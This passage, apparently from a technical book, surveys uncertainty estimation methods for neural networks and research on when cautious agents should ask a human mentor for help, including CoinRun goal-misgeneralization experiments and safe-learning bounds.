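Some methods measure only how unfamiliar an input is, without predicting what would happen. *Random network distillation* uses two networks of the same design. The first, the target, has random weights that never change. The second learns to match the target's outputs on the training inputs. It will usually match them well on similar inputs and badly elsewhere, so its squared error can measure novelty. The method takes one extra training run and doesn't use rewards or labels.

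The error in imitating a meaningless function can indicate how large the errors of a useful one are. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error of the imitation equals the variance of a deep ensemble. In the two-weight network, training makes the imitator match the target on the old feed, where the prediction is the sum of the weights. Training doesn't affect the difference between the imitator's weights, which is its prediction on the new feed. The two networks' predictions there are therefore still independent, each with a variance of 2. Their expected squared difference is 4, and half of that is 2, the ensemble's variance (1.41 squared).

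Zanger and colleagues extend the result to networks with several outputs. An imitator with K outputs gives an estimate with exactly the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of K + 1 separate networks. They also construct a target that makes the imitation errors behave like random draws from an exact Bayesian posterior centred on zero. Adding one of these errors to an ordinary prediction gives one plausible function, much as choosing a value of z does in an epinet.

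Real networks have finite width and, unlike infinitely wide ones, change their internal representations of inputs as they learn. In a small experiment with ten training points, the gap between imitation error and ensemble variance shrank as the networks became wider, including at widths used in practice. Zanger and colleagues leave open how imitation error and ensemble variance compare when changes in these representations matter.

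Other novelty measures use one network to turn each input into a list of features, then calculate how far a new input's features are from those of the training data. *Deep deterministic uncertainty*, for example, fits a set of normal distributions to the training features and treats a low density as epistemic uncertainty. This takes a single pass through the network. But a trained network may map very different inputs to the same features, since training a classifier doesn't require it to keep details that don't help with its task. Designers therefore limit how much each layer can stretch or compress distances. Gillis and Trappenberg rate some of these methods about as good as ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but warn that their reliability depends on the architecture and the details of training.

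A pessimistic agent needs more than a measure of novelty. A plant feed in a new colour of bag and one with a new chemical may be equally novel, and a novelty measure can't show which could kill the plants. The agent can subtract reward for novelty, but the designer still has to decide how much to subtract per unit.

### Evidence and sets of probabilities

*Evidential networks* are meant to output the strength of the evidence along with the prediction. For two outcomes, the network outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which act roughly like counts of past successes and failures. The predicted probability of success is a/(a + b), and the total a + b shows how much evidence supports it. The prediction is 0.5 whether a and b are both 5 or both 500, but the evidence is weak in the first case and strong in the second.

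This takes no more computation than an ordinary network, but the training data contains no correct answer for the total. Each record shows whether the plants thrived, not how many similar records there were, so the total depends heavily on an extra term that the designers add to the training loss. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that with many of these losses, epistemic uncertainty doesn't shrink as data accumulates. The basic version can also report strong evidence far from any data, for the same reason that ordinary networks are overconfident there. *Prior networks* reduce this problem by training on examples of unfamiliar inputs, but this helps only if those examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network later encounters. *Posterior networks* instead estimate how densely the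 training data covers the area around an input.

Manchingal and colleagues argue that no single probability distribution can express ignorance, so they recommend using sets of distributions, called *credal sets*. A Bayesian who knows nothing about a feed and one who has seen it succeed in half of many trials may both give it a 0.5 probability of success. A credal set might contain every probability of success between 0.2 and 0.9.

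*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) develops the *random-set neural network* in detail. This network produces such a range by assigning belief to groups of outcomes as well as single ones. It might assign 0.2 to "thrives", 0.1 to "dies" and the remaining 0.7 to "one or the other". The probability of thriving then ranges from 0.2, if all of the 0.7 belongs to "dies", to 0.9, if it all belongs to "thrives". A pessimistic agent could use the 0.2. Even ten outcomes have 1,013 possible groups of two or more, so the method selects a small number of groups, such as twenty, before training.

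The argument against Bayesian methods is weaker for pessimistic agents than for forecasters. A posterior spread across the three predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 represents ignorance well until somebody averages them, and a pessimistic agent doesn't average over models. Manchingal and colleagues also object that somebody must choose a prior even where there is no knowledge to base it on, which applies to every agent in Cohen and Hutter's tradition. Credal sets reduce the need for a precise prior, much as infra-Bayesianism does. But a network still has to predict the belief in each group of outcomes, and far from the data that prediction is an extrapolation like any other.

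### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* can attach a guarantee to any of these methods, or to a network with no uncertainty estimate at all. It needs examples that the network didn't train on. To find a lower bound on an action's reward, the program does the following:

1. It sets aside n examples and compares the network's predictions with the true rewards.
2. For each example, it calculates the overestimate, which is the prediction minus the true reward.
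3. It sorts the overestimates and finds the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable rate of failure. Call this number q.
4. For a new action, it reports the prediction minus q.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest overestimate, and the bound is guaranteed to hold with a probability of at least 90%. The proof requires the examples and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, as in a shuffled deck of cards. The new overestimate is then equally likely to take any position in the ranking of all 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but its large overestimates then make q large.

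The 90% is an average over all cases. If a tenth of nights are frosty, the bounds could hold on every mild night and fail on every frosty one. Some versions let q vary with the input, which makes the bounds more informative but still doesn't guarantee 90% for each kind of night. Manchingal and colleagues also object that the method basically measures aleatoric uncertainty, since it records how large errors usually are rather than what the network has yet to learn.

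An agent that optimises breaks the assumption of exchangeability. The thousand feed mixtures from earlier all have a true value of 0 and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. For α = 0.1, q is about 1.28. If somebody picks a mixture at random, the bound holds nine times in ten. But the agent picks the mixture with the highest estimate, which is typically 3.24, so its lower bound is 1.96 even though the true value is 0. The bound would hold for the agent's choice only if all thousand estimates were below 1.28, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁶.

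The designers could recalibrate on actions the agent has chosen, but only after it has taken them, and every later change to its policy can make the new calibration out of date. Guarding against rare dangers also requires a very small α. With fewer than 1/α − 1 examples, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, and no finite bound exists. For the one-in-200,000 level in the earlier example of unprecedented events, the program would need about 200,000 examples, all exchangeable with the action it is about to evaluate.

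## How far can the estimates be trusted in unfamiliar situations?

Uncertainty estimates usually get worse as a network's inputs become less like its training data. Ensembles have held up better than most other methods, but they also become overconfident, and their members can all make the same mistake. Better methods could correct some of these errors but not all of them, because the training data is compatible with many different behaviours in situations it doesn't cover.

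### What the usual scores measure

Most of the evidence comes from supervised learning, where a network learns to predict labels that people or instruments have supplied. The most common score is the *expected calibration error*. It sorts N predictions into groups by stated confidence, then compares each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s} \frac{n_s}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_s - \text{confidence}_s\right|$$

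Here $n_s$ is the number of predictions in group s. If the greenhouse program predicts the night's weather with 90% confidence on 80 nights and is right on 72 of them, that group has no gap. If it is 60% confident on another 20 nights and right on 8, that group's gap is 0.2 and the overall error is 0.04.

A program can get a perfect score by giving the long-run frequency of frost as its estimate every night, which is useless for deciding when to turn on the heating. Rare situations also have little effect on the score. If five test nights in a thousand are unlike the rest, failing on all five raises the error by at most 0.005.

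The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, has a similar weakness. If a disaster has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the program puts it at 1 in 100,000, the score worsens by about one millionth. The negative log-likelihood worsens much more for that mistake, but only if the disaster occurs in the test data. Scores for joint predictions can reveal differences that all these scores miss, as in the earlier example of two beliefs about a coin.

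For inputs with no correct label, such as the pizza in the earlier cat-and-dog example, researchers test *out-of-distribution detection*. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so halving them all leaves it unchanged. But in the earlier example of a thousand untested feeds, halving the uncertainties made the agent choose an untested feed almost every time.

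### Calibration as the inputs change

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of these methods under distribution shift. The researchers trained networks on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and ImageNet with a thousand, then altered the test photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. A blurred photograph of a frog still shows a frog, so the researchers could use the original labels to check predictions on all 80 altered versions of each test set. The table gives the median calibration error over those versions and the error that the worst quarter exceeded.

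| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and mildly distorted photographs, but its error grew quickly as the distortions became stronger. On a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, where the shift replaced categories with random ones, it made calibration worse, with a median error of 0.113 compared with 0.097 for the ordinary network.

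Ensembles did best overall, and five members gave most of the benefit. Using a larger network did not help. Even so, the ensemble's calibration error on CIFAR-10 tripled between the median distortion and the worst quarter. On handwritten digits, a variational method beat the ensemble under strong shift, with the best Brier score, despite having the lowest accuracy on normal test data.

Inputs from outside all the known classes were harder. In one test, networks trained to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA also received sequences from 60 other classes. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct, so an agent that acted on those predictions would have been wrong more than a third of the time.

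### Why near-exact Bayesian inference did worse

These failures may occur because the methods only approximate Bayes' rule. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested a much closer approximation. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that simulates a particle sliding over the landscape of possible weights. The calculation ran on 512 specialised processors, and for CIFAR-10 it took as much computing as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

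On familiar photographs, the posterior's predictions were better than those of an ensemble of 50 networks in both accuracy and likelihood. On distorted photographs, they were the worst of the five methods tested, and under strong distortion even a single ordinary network did better. However, the posterior was slightly better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with an AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.85 when those inputs were photographs of house numbers.

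A follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), explained the poor predictions. It starts with pictures of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value 0, so the weights attached to it don't affect any training prediction, and their posterior stays equal to their prior. If noise later lights up a corner pixel, the network multiplies the pixel's value by a weight drawn at random from the prior.

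Ordinary training avoids this problem because it penalizes large weights. No data counteracts this penalty on the unused weights, so it pushes them to 0 and the network ignores the corner.

The greenhouse might have a smoke sensor that reads 0 in every record. Consider one unit of a network, whose output is

$$\max(0,\ 1 + w\,s)$$

where s is the sensor reading and the weight w has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On every recorded night, the output is 1. When the sensor first reads 2, an ordinary network with w = 0 still outputs 1. The Bayesian network's possible outputs have an average of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Without the cut-off at 0, the positive and negative weights would cancel out and the average would stay at 1. This is why the effect on predictions appears in neural networks but not in linear models.

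The same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data, which is common in photographs because neighbouring pixels are alike. Noise breaks these patterns, while rotating or shifting a picture mostly preserves them, and noise and blur degraded the Bayesian networks most. On the original CIFAR-10 photographs, a Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary one, but under the strongest pixelation it classified 44% correctly and the ordinary network 69%.

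These results are less damaging for a pessimistic agent than for a classifier. The classifier averages the possible outputs, and the random weights make that average less accurate. A pessimistic agent can use the standard deviation of 1.5 as a warning that the records contain no information about a positive smoke reading. The agent might be too cautious if the reading is due to dust, but the ordinary network would give it no warning if the reading were due to a fire.

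The follow-up paper proposes a prior that gives weights a small variance in directions where the training inputs don't vary. This substantially improved accuracy and made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles, though they still did worse than an ordinary network when the contrast of the photographs changed. For the smoke sensor, the new prior would keep w close to 0. This would make the network more accurate in the presence of dust, but it amounts to assuming, without evidence, that smoke hardly matters.

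### Errors that the members share

The most direct criticism of current methods concerns errors that disagreement doesn't reveal. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that epistemic uncertainty estimates are "fundamentally incomplete". Their argument uses a standard decomposition of prediction error. Let f be the true average outcome for some input, σ² the variance of the noise, and $\hat f$ the prediction of a network that depends on a random dataset D and a random seed γ. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of training. The expected squared error is then

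$$\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\left(f-\mathbb{E}[\hat f]\right)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\left[\text{Var}_{\gamma}(\hat f)\right]}_{\text{variance from the seed}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\left(\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[\hat f]\right)}_{\text{variance from the data}}$$

Only the first term is aleatoric. The bias is the error left after averaging over every dataset and seed. A network that is too simple can cause it, but in large networks it comes mainly from limited data and the penalties that keep training stable. The members of an ensemble share one dataset and differ only in their seeds, so their disagreement measures the third term and misses the second and fourth.

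A network that learns to predict noise also counts its own bias as noise. The variance it learns is on average $\sigma^2 + (f-\hat f)^2$, the true noise variance plus the squared error of its prediction. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and every member of an ensemble overestimates a reward by 0.3, each learns a variance of about 0.10. Because the members agree, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero, and its estimate of noise is far too high. An agent that subtracts only the disagreement will leave the overestimate uncorrected. MOPO's penalty would reflect the error because it uses the predicted standard deviations. This may partly explain why the best measure in Lu and colleagues' tests of simulators combined disagreement with predicted noise.

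To compare the estimates with the true variance, Jiménez and colleagues generated data from a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. They drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each, so that the spread of the 200 predictions included variation from both the data and the seeds. With 100 training points, the variance of these predictions averaged 0.041, while the estimate from an ensemble of ten networks was 0.007. With 500 points, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004. On the left of the curve, the ensemble's members smoothed out the oscillations in similar ways, so the estimated variance was low even though the predictions were wrong.

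They repeated the test on records of 1.2 million New York taxi trips, divided into 100 separate parts with five networks trained on each. The networks predicted the logarithm of a trip's duration. These are the average variances:

| | Average variance |
|---|---|
| Measured, from data and seeds | 0.0129 |
| Measured, from seeds alone | 0.0096 |
| Ensemble | 0.0083 |
| Dropout | 0.0106 |
| Variational method | 0.0055 |
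| Laplace approximation | 0.0137 |
| Gaussian process | 0.0636 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.1148 |

The ensemble's variance is about two-thirds of the measured total, which makes its standard deviation about 20% too small. In the example of the thousand untested feeds, an error of only 13% was enough to bring the best untested feed level with the tested one. The measured total also doesn't include bias.

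Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. This is sensible for ensembles, but their results show that it isn't safe for every method. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's estimate for taxi trips was nine times the measured variance, and the Laplace approximation's estimate for the artificial curve with 100 points was about a hundred times too high. They attribute the high Bayesian estimates to a failure to learn the underlying function from so little data. An agent that relied on these estimates would probably be too cautious to act.

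The measured variance is also a limited standard for pessimistic agents because all the datasets come from the same source. If the greenhouse's region had never had a hard frost, a hundred datasets would contain no frost either, and the networks trained on them might all agree about what frost does. Jiménez and colleagues list distribution shift as a separate source of uncertainty but leave it out of their decomposition.

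### Can a model be trusted locally?

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, offers a partial reply. It concerns models that output a whole distribution Ψ over the probability of an event, as an ensemble does. Such a model is *epistemically calibrated* if, for every Ψ it can report,

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{the model reports } \Psi) = \text{the mean of } \Psi$$

For example, if three networks give each plant in a group survival chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, half the group should survive. Half should also survive in a group where all three networks give 0.5. Ordinary calibration allows errors in these two groups to cancel out, because both have an average forecast of 0.5. If 80% survived in the first group and 20% in an equally large second group, the average forecast would still look perfectly calibrated.

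Hoarau proves that this condition holds exactly when the members' average squared distance from the observed frequency equals the variance they report. For the three predictions, both are 0.107 if the frequency is 0.5, but if it is 0.8, the average squared distance is 0.197 while the variance is still 0.107. Hoarau turns the difference between the two quantities into a score, the *expected epistemic calibration error*, by grouping test cases with similar sets of predictions.

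The paper also proves an impossibility theorem. If a model is epistemically calibrated, the spread of its predictions contains no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives, so the spread can't reveal bias. Hoarau presents this as compatible with the criticism by Jiménez and colleagues. Nobody can estimate all of a model's epistemic uncertainty, because the bias is unknown, but users can trust the model "locally" if it passes the test.

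On CIFAR-10 photographs reduced to short lists of features, dropout and a closely related method did well on the new score. Random forests (collections of decision trees) did worst among the methods suited to the test. Bayesian logistic regression, which separates two classes with a straight boundary, was almost perfectly epistemically calibrated on artificial data that suited it but poorly calibrated on photographs. The score thus depended heavily on whether a model's assumptions matched the data. None of the experiments involved distribution shift.

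One weakness of the test as a guide for pessimistic agents is that it groups all cases with the same set of predictions, though the situations may be very different. If mild and frosty nights both produce predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the survival rate could be 60% on the mild nights and zero on the frosty ones, and the model would still pass if the overall rate were 50%. Hoarau acknowledges that this differs from the approach of Jiménez and colleagues, who define bias separately for each input.

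More seriously, the test doesn't check whether the spread is the right size. The algebra in Hoarau's proof shows that the squared distance exceeds the variance by exactly the squared gap between the observed frequency and the mean, so the variance cancels out when the test compares the two. Someone could replace a well-calibrated forecaster that predicts 0.5 with two members that predict 0.4 and 0.6, or 0.1 and 0.9, and either pair would pass. A pessimistic agent that uses the lowest prediction would act on 0.4 with the first pair and 0.1 with the second. Tests of joint predictions can detect this difference, since the two pairs give different probabilities that several plants on the same feed will all survive.

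### The case against evidential networks

Evidential networks, which report an amount of evidence along with each prediction, have a more basic fault. In a common version, the network reports a distribution over the probability p of success, and training minimises the expected squared error over that distribution. For an outcome y, this equals

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-p)^2\right] = \left(y-\mathbb{E}[p]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(p)$$

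The second term is smallest when the variance is 0. A network trained on ten trials of a feed, five of them successful, can therefore reduce its loss by outputting evidence equivalent to a thousand trials, and reduce it further with a million. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) summarises proofs that putting all the probability on a single point minimises the losses used for evidential networks.

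Designers prevent this collapse by stopping training early or adding a term that rewards spread, so the reported uncertainty depends on their choices. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) concludes that it is meaningful only for comparing one input with another. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) finds that the reported uncertainty need not vanish even with infinite data. It concludes that when these methods do well on practical tasks, they do so despite poor uncertainty estimates.

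When Jiménez and colleagues increased the training data for the artificial curve from 100 to 500 points, the true variance fell by two-thirds, but the evidential network's estimate rose from 0.003 to 0.013. The click-model paper still uses the method as a heuristic. That may be enough for ranking search results, but a pessimistic agent has to subtract a specific amount for uncertainty.

### Rankings that depend on the test

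Recent comparisons cover more methods and find no single best one. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on ImageNet with the same underlying network. A single ordinary network was highly competitive in *selective prediction*, where a model may decline to answer the questions it is least sure about. Ensembles and several other methods clearly beat the single network at detecting images very unlike the training data. Evidential methods did badly in both tests.

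Some of the best methods report ordinary distributions, and others report sets of probabilities. Manchingal and colleagues, who argue that only sets can express ignorance, had found that their own set-based methods outperformed Bayesian networks and ensembles on CIFAR-10. Hofman and colleagues' results suggest that, at least for selective prediction, how a method builds its underlying ensemble matters more than whether it reports distributions or sets.

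In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) examined whether the usual tests measure epistemic uncertainty at all, using photographs that many people had labelled. If half the annotators see a cat and half see a dog, the correct prediction is about 0.5 for each, and any error beyond what this disagreement makes unavoidable comes from the network. This excess error, called the *regret*, is close to what a pessimistic agent needs to know.

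Fourteen methods ranked very differently at identifying regret than at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and some were near the top on one test and near the bottom on another. The rankings on each test changed little when the researchers repeated it with new random seeds, so chance does not explain the differences between tests. A designer who chose a method for its detection score could easily end up with a poor estimate of error. But the regret test needs labels from many people, so it too is easiest to run on familiar kinds of input.

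Paplhám and colleagues also cite a 2024 comparison of nineteen methods in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations of at least 0.78. An agent that penalised such an epistemic estimate would often avoid actions whose outcomes are merely noisy. But the true quantities may also be correlated, since networks often make their worst errors on ambiguous inputs.

### Defects that better methods could repair

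Whether a network's uncertainty rises on unfamiliar images can depend on its design. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* took detectors that locate objects in photographs and tested them on other kinds of image. On pictures of tattoos, the accuracy of one detector, Faster R-CNN, fell by 76%, and its average uncertainty nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57, which would have given a user some warning. Another, RT-DETRx, lost 69% of its accuracy, but its uncertainty barely changed. Both detectors were tested on the same images, so the images alone don't explain why RT-DETRx's uncertainty changed so little.

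Better estimates of how densely the training data covers a region can also help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (2026) studied models that connect images with text. Under distribution shift, methods that modelled this density more accurately were generally better at ranking the models' errors. The paper's method had a perfect rank correlation in all nine of its shift tests, while an older method's correlation was close to zero on average and varied widely between runs.

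Training each ensemble member on a different random sample of the records should also capture some of the variance from the data that ensembles otherwise miss, although in Jiménez and colleagues' experiments this still understated the total variance. Bias is harder to fix, but a designer can look for it by comparing predictions with new measurements where it is possible to take them.

### What no method can know

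Every method is also limited by its data. Two greenhouses could have identical records even though an untried feed is harmless in one and poisonous in the other. A program given only the records must produce the same estimate for both. If it puts the risk at 1%, it is badly wrong about the second greenhouse, and more computing won't help because the records would be the same. The true world and its twin in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof are such a pair.

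A program can't avoid the problem by reporting complete ignorance about anything new, because every situation is new in some respect. For example, the records may not include a night with a temperature of exactly 14.37 degrees and a humidity of 71.2%. An agent that treated every such difference as a possible danger could never act without its mentor. The program therefore has to treat some differences as unimportant, and the records can't fully determine which.

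The smoke sensor shows how much depends on this choice. The sensor has always read 0, so three different assumptions about it fit the records equally well. Under ordinary training it doesn't matter, under the standard Bayesian prior it could matter a lot in either direction, and under the follow-up paper's prior it matters very little.

Tests with distorted photographs favour the first and third assumptions, because the distortions are designed to leave the correct label unchanged. A network can recognise a blurred frog by ignoring the blur. But a pessimistic agent needs to guard against unfamiliar features that do change the outcome. A method could therefore rank higher on these tests by becoming less sensitive to the differences the agent needs to notice.

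A pessimistic agent only has to assign enough probability to disaster in the unfamiliar region, which is a weaker requirement than predicting accurately what happens there. A suitable prior can provide that probability even when the data can't. But in the earlier safety example, the agent had to take account of models with a probability of about one in 200,000. Without data from the unfamiliar region, no score can show whether a network's prior gives a particular danger that much weight.

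## Can an agent tell when to ask for help?

Current agents can't reliably tell when they need help. When researchers moved the goal in a simple video game, standard methods of detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random. Theorists have proved that an agent can avoid irreparable mistakes while asking less and less often, but their proofs assume the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar each situation is.

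Cohen and Hutter's ideal agent asks for help when a hypothesis sampled from its posterior predicts clearly more reward than the agent expects from its own cautious plan. Practical agents usually ask when some measure of uncertainty or novelty crosses a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the mentor ends up making most of the decisions, and if it is too high, the agent acts in situations it doesn't understand.

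### The coin that moves

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past monsters and gaps to collect a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so an agent can earn full reward by learning either "get the coin" or "go to the right-hand wall". If the coin is somewhere else during testing, the trained agent typically runs past it to the wall. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

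*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking for help could prevent this. The researchers trained one agent with the coin at the far right and a second agent, the mentor, with the coin in random places. They then tested the first agent on 1,000 levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. Whenever the agent's uncertainty crossed a threshold, the mentor chose its action for one time step. The researchers varied the threshold and plotted the average reward against the percentage of steps on which the agent asked for help. A better method gives a higher average reward for the same number of requests.

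Five of the rules used the probabilities that the agent gave to its possible actions. Under one of them, the agent asked for help when the highest probability was low. With each of the five, the agent earned more than it did alone, even with few requests, and the five did not differ significantly. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the wall and found no coin, and rarely when it reached the coin.

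With an uncertainty threshold that 20% of training steps would have exceeded, the agent asked for help on very close to 20% of test steps. The same was true of other percentages, so here too the agent was about as uncertain in the changed game as in the original.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a network that learns to place familiar observations close to a central point and uses distance from that point as a measure of novelty. It did better than the five rules, especially when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. But asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did about as well as Deep SVDD and clearly better than the five rules. Trinh and colleagues suspect random requests helped because many came early, before the agent had gone wrong.

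To find out how much better an agent could do, they trained two more programs to decide when the mentor should act, using the changed game, which real designers wouldn't have for training. Both programs did far better than every other method, and better than the mentor alone. The program that was given the raw image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that was given only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay.

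Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all, probably because the agent could earn its reward in training without noticing the coin. No measure of uncertainty that relies on those features can respond to the coin's position.

A pessimistic agent could have the same problem. Suppose it considers two hypotheses, that the coin gives the reward and that the wall does. If the coin gives the reward, running past it earns nothing, so the agent would look for a plan that does well under both hypotheses, or ask for help. But an agent that doesn't represent the coin can't form the coin hypothesis, so it can't take that hypothesis into account when it evaluates the worst case.

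More varied training can prevent this particular failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could later find it anywhere in the level. But designers can vary the coin's position only if they realise it matters.

### Handing over for the rest of the level

In a follow-up study by Czempin and colleagues (2026), the mentor kept control until the end of the level. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, summarises the results and argues that this arrangement suits high-stakes work, where a mentor should take over whenever uncertainty is substantial.

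The baseline decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over to the mentor. If the agent averages 8 on its own and the mentor averages 9.5, for example, handing over half the levels gives an average of 8.75. The average score rises in a straight line with the percentage of levels handed over, so a method that scores above that line is choosing better than chance.

Ensembles and Deep SVDD did not beat this baseline. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asked for help when its highest action probability was low. Under the other, it asked with the same small probability at every step.

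The second rule works because failed attempts last longer. Suppose the agent asks for help with probability 0.005 at each step. If it collects the coin after 60 steps, the chance that it has asked by then is only 26%. If it is still at the wall after 1,000 steps, the chance is over 99%. The mentor therefore takes over most of the failing levels and few of the successful ones, even though the rule doesn't depend on what is happening in the game.

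Plaut suggests that the detectors failed because they come from research in which unfamiliar inputs look more obviously different. In CoinRun, only a small yellow object has moved. Even the best rules had only moderate success, and Plaut warns that asking after a long delay works only because running to the wall is harmless. If the wrong goal were deadly, many requests would come too late. Plaut proposes testing a version of CoinRun in which reaching the wrong goal kills the agent.

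Giving the mentor control for the rest of the level may also explain why the rule based on the highest action probability did so much better than in 2024. The agent tends to ask for help at the wall, after it has missed the coin. A mentor who keeps control can go back for the coin, but one who controls only a single step can do little.

Robots have similar problems. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses one detector to catch erratic behaviour as quickly as possible and another to catch robots that behave consistently but make no progress. The second detector needs a longer period of observation. The CoinRun agent also behaves consistently without making progress. If its confident mistake did immediate harm, a detector that relies on signs of failure would catch it too late.

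### Nineteen tasks and no best method

CoinRun could be an unusually hard case. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods on 19 tasks, including grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. The agent first mastered one version of a task alone, then faced a changed version with a mentor it had never worked with. It could hand control to the mentor and take it back at any time. Each step under the mentor's control reduced the agent's reward by a fraction α of the mentor's average reward per step, so at α = 1, an agent that left everything to the mentor would earn about zero. The researchers combined the results for several values of α into one score.

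No method was best on more than three of the 19 tasks. Asking for help at random, with a tuned probability, beat more sophisticated methods on several tasks. Rules based on action probabilities did significantly better than Deep SVDD on ten tasks.

The researchers had to choose the thresholds without using the changed tasks, so they used the original ones. They trained a deliberately weak agent to serve as the learner and used the fully trained agent as its mentor. This method requires a rough idea of how badly the real agent will do after the change, and the researchers excluded tasks for which they couldn't make a suitable weak agent.

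Choosing the threshold by its true test performance helped little on most tasks. But programs that learned when to ask by practising on the changed tasks did substantially better on ten of the 19. Danesh and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is the simplicity of the rules, since a single threshold on one number can't express a good strategy for asking.

### Asking when nothing similar has happened

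Plaut and co-authors call the earlier example of the two unmarked doors, where a wrong choice is permanent, "Heaven or Hell". If a mentor knows the right door, the agent can solve the problem by asking one question. But the agent must still work out which of its many decisions are like this one.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the overall chance of avoiding it. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from what a mentor does when asked for help.

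Their first result is that, in general, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid it with certainty. But the agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough for standard algorithms to learn.

Both results use an assumption called *local generalization*:

$$\left|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

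Here μ(s, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action there, and L is a fixed number. If the agent is in state s and copies what the mentor did in state s′, the risk changes by at most L times the distance between the states. Suppose the mentor opened the greenhouse vent at 30 degrees and L is 0.001 per degree. Copying that decision at 30.5 degrees adds at most 0.0005 to the risk.

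*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to agents that must also earn reward. At each step, its agent does the following:

1. It runs a standard learning algorithm, which proposes an action by predicting what the mentor would do.
2. It finds the most similar remembered state in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If the distance to that state is more than a threshold ε, it asks, copies the mentor's action and remembers it.
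4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks for help on randomly chosen steps to keep improving its predictions. When it acts alone, a wrong prediction causes at most Lε of harm. The designers set ε smaller for longer runs, and ε shrinks faster than the number of wrong predictions grows. The expected total harm from these mistakes therefore approaches zero as the planned run gets longer.

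If a state consists of n numbers and the run lasts T steps, both the number of questions and the shortfall from the mentor's reward grow no faster than about

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

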